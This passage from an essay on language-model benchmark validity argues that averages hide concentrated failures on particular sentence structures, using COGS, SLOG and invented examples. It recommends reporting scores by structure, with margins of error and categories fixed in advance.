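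*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports how common such problems are. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61%, the definition described an ability made up of several others, the case where an average is most likely to mislead. The paper recommends measuring each component separately. It also found that 81% of the benchmarks used exact match for at least part of the scoring, and 21% required a structured output format that might be difficult in itself.

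The review depended a good deal on judgment. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though Bean and colleagues accepted a remark that the tasks were realistic as evidence.

In one of their examples, a missing structure can escape notice without any training split. The AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problem writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model can score well on it and still fail on problems with large, awkward numbers. Breaking down the AIME scores wouldn't reveal this, because the test has too few such problems to form a group.

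### Do the types measure a single ability?

Correlations between test scores are one kind of evidence for construct validity. If several tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). Their scores on these tests should correlate less with their scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats both as conditions for trusting that a set of benchmarks estimates one general capability. The same check works for item types within a benchmark.

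Yao and Koller's table contains eight sequence-to-sequence systems without structure-aware data augmentation. Their average scores on the lexical types range from 73% to 99%, but all eight score 0% on modified subjects. On nested clauses, six score 0% and the best scores 12%. Higher lexical scores therefore came with no visible gain on modified subjects, which suggests that the lexical and structural types measure different things.

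This evidence is weaker than it looks because so many scores are zero. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a narrow range of scores makes it hard to detect a relationship. Under exact match, an output with one wrong symbol scores zero, the same as nonsense, so the better systems may have made progress that the scores don't show.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for a similar pattern in individual items. They ranked six language models by overall performance on a benchmark and asked each model every question 20 times. If a benchmark measured one ability, a stronger model should do at least as well as a weaker one on every item. They flagged an item when weaker models beat stronger ones by a large enough margin that chance should flag at most about 5% of items if stronger models really were at least as good on every item.

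On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the method flagged 4% to 8% of the items, depending on the set of six models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it flagged 48% to 58%. Some of the flagged questions have faulty answers or scoring. Others may test knowledge that doesn't follow the overall ranking, since a model can be strong in physics and weak in chemistry. The method also assumes the ranking is correct, but the order of two models with almost the same overall score means little. On GSM8K, the flagged share ranged from 4% to 28% across sets of models. Still, the contrast between MATH and GPQA suggests that a single number summarizes some benchmarks much better than others.

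### Two models with the same average

An average can also hide which model is better for a given purpose. In this invented example, a benchmark has the same number of items for each of four structures.

| Structure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | 98% | 84% |
| Questions | 94% | 80% |
| Nested clauses | 88% | 74% |
| Modified subjects | 40% | 82% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

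Suppose 70% of the sentences that users write to a travel assistant are simple statements, 20% are questions, 5% have nested clauses and 5% have modified subjects. If each structure is as hard for the models in real use as on the benchmark, Model 1 will get 93.8% of the sentences right and Model 2 will get 82.6%. If a law firm's contracts consist of 30% simple statements, 20% nested clauses and 50% modified subjects, Model 1 will get 67.0% right and Model 2 will get 81.0%.

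Model 1 is 14 points better on three of the structures and 42 points worse on modified subjects, so if u is the fraction of sentences with a modified subject,

`lead of Model 1 = 14 × (1 − u) − 42 × u = 14 − 56 × u`

The models tie when u is 25%, which is also the share the benchmark's makers chose. Model 1 is better for anyone who encounters modified subjects less often than that, and Model 2 is better for anyone who encounters them more often.

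Koh and colleagues generalize this idea by describing a population as a mixture of domains, such as regions or hospitals, each with its own weight. A model's expected accuracy is the weighted average of its accuracies in the domains. In their example, a model identifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. If 90% of a user's images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, the weighted average would be 53%, which would barely reflect the poor results in Africa. They therefore score models on this dataset by accuracy in their worst region.

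Weighting by use estimates how many errors a user should expect, but it doesn't account for how serious each one is. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff as saying that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom might need 99%. Usage data can also understate the need for a structure, because people stop writing sentences that a system keeps getting wrong.

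### When one solved structure looks like a general advance

As models approach 100% on a benchmark's easier types, further gains in overall accuracy increasingly have to come from the remaining structures. On COGS, T5 could gain at most 2.6 points overall by perfecting the 18 lexical types, but 13.9 points from the three structural types, including about 4.8 from modified subjects alone. A new model could therefore score 88% to T5's 83% just by learning that subjects can take prepositional phrases, though the higher score would make it appear better at interpreting sentences in general.

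The improvement can have a single source even when it is spread over several types of question. Of the April 2026 system's 5,539 failures on SLOG, 3,586 were on questions about the object of an active verb. If its developers fixed that problem, its score would rise by 21 points, from 67.3% to 88.4%, with gains on four types of question. The scores by type would then look like broad progress.

One can tell these cases apart by testing the model on structures the developers did not work on. If they added examples of modified subjects to the training data, a gain on modified subjects is expected, so a gain on center embedding would be more informative. This works only if the developers keep some structures out of the whole development process, including the choice between versions of the model. Outsiders can't confirm this for large language models with private training data, so a sudden improvement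 on one structure may only mean that similar examples have entered the training data.

A small rise in the average can also hide losses. Reynolds constructs three cases in which a model's average doesn't change between two conditions. In the first, no item changes. In the second, 50 items each gain 0.20 points out of a possible 1, and 50 lose the same amount. In the third, no item changes, but ten items have a high risk of serious error in both conditions. Reynolds also cites 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median change in the average was 0.7 percentage points, while the median of the average change per item was 6.8 points. Many of the comparisons share questions or use related models, so they amount to far fewer than 32 independent results.

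### How to report a concentrated drop

The arguments so far point to a fuller report than a single score:

- the accuracy on each structure, in-distribution and OOD, with the number of items and a margin of error;
- the worst structure, with its score from items that played no part in choosing it;
- the full score beside the score after removal, with the fraction of items removed and the result of removing the same number at random;
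- the list of structures, fixed before anyone tests the model, and the weights behind any average.

Fixing the list in advance keeps an analyst from defining the categories to fit the errors. Reynolds gives an invented example of a law firm that wants an AI system to draft memos for a lawyer to check. The firm plans to test 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods, and it sets the passing standard beforehand. For each kind of request, the firm must have 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the checked memos have a serious defect, and no memo may contain a citation that can't be traced.

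In the invented results, one of the 200 memos on termination clauses has a defect, so the upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35% and the system passes. On notice periods, 18 memos have defects and the system fails. Judged by the overall rate of 4.75%, the system would have failed for both uses. The firm separated the two kinds of request from the start, so it can use the system for termination clauses without having picked that group because it did well.

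Reporting T5's results on COGS this way would take only a few lines. A careful author would add that COGS gives no estimate for any other structure.

Reports also need enough detail to answer questions that their authors didn't think of. Reynolds recommends keeping the outputs and scores for individual items, or giving auditors access if the data are sensitive. Later researchers can then regroup the items, as happened with the SLOG questions that ask about objects.

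### Objections to scores by structure

Scoring each structure separately means fewer items per score, so each score is less precise. At an accuracy of 80%, a score from 1,000 items has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. With 50 items, the margin is 11 points. A program-generated benchmark can avoid this by including more items, but a benchmark of 500 hand-written questions would have only 25 for each of 20 equally sized structures, too few for a reliable score. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so scores by structure might just give readers more noise to interpret.

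Reporting the worst structure makes this problem more serious. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 structures, with 50 test items for each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average, and a reader might mistake it for a real weakness. Reynolds recommends splitting the data here too, using one half to identify the worst group and the other to measure its accuracy, though this widens the margin of error. Statistical models can also reduce the noise by pulling the scores of small groups toward the overall average, but they can hide a real failure on a rare structure.

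The way a benchmark is divided into structures is partly arbitrary, as the rival labels for SLOG's questions show. The overall score is partly arbitrary too, because the benchmark's makers chose the proportion of each structure. An analyst can at least report results under two reasonable divisions. If the drop is concentrated under both, the result depends less on the labels.

Fixing the divisions in advance also has a drawback, since the most useful pattern may be one that nobody expected. Researchers can still report unexpected patterns, label them as exploratory, and test them on new items.

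The score after removal is the easiest of these figures to abuse. In the example with 20 equally difficult structures, deleting the five with the lowest scores would raise the model's average from 80% to about 82%, even though those five scored lowest only by chance. Removing a structure that really is difficult can raise the average much more, and a developer can present the higher score as the model's "true" performance with an outlier removed.

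Removing results from a test is fair only if the claim about the system is narrowed to match. The law firm can ignore the results on notice periods if its lawyers stop using the system for them. T5's 97% fairly describes its performance for someone who will only give it familiar sentence patterns. But a developer who deletes modified subjects from the test and still advertises a system that understands English has removed evidence against that claim.
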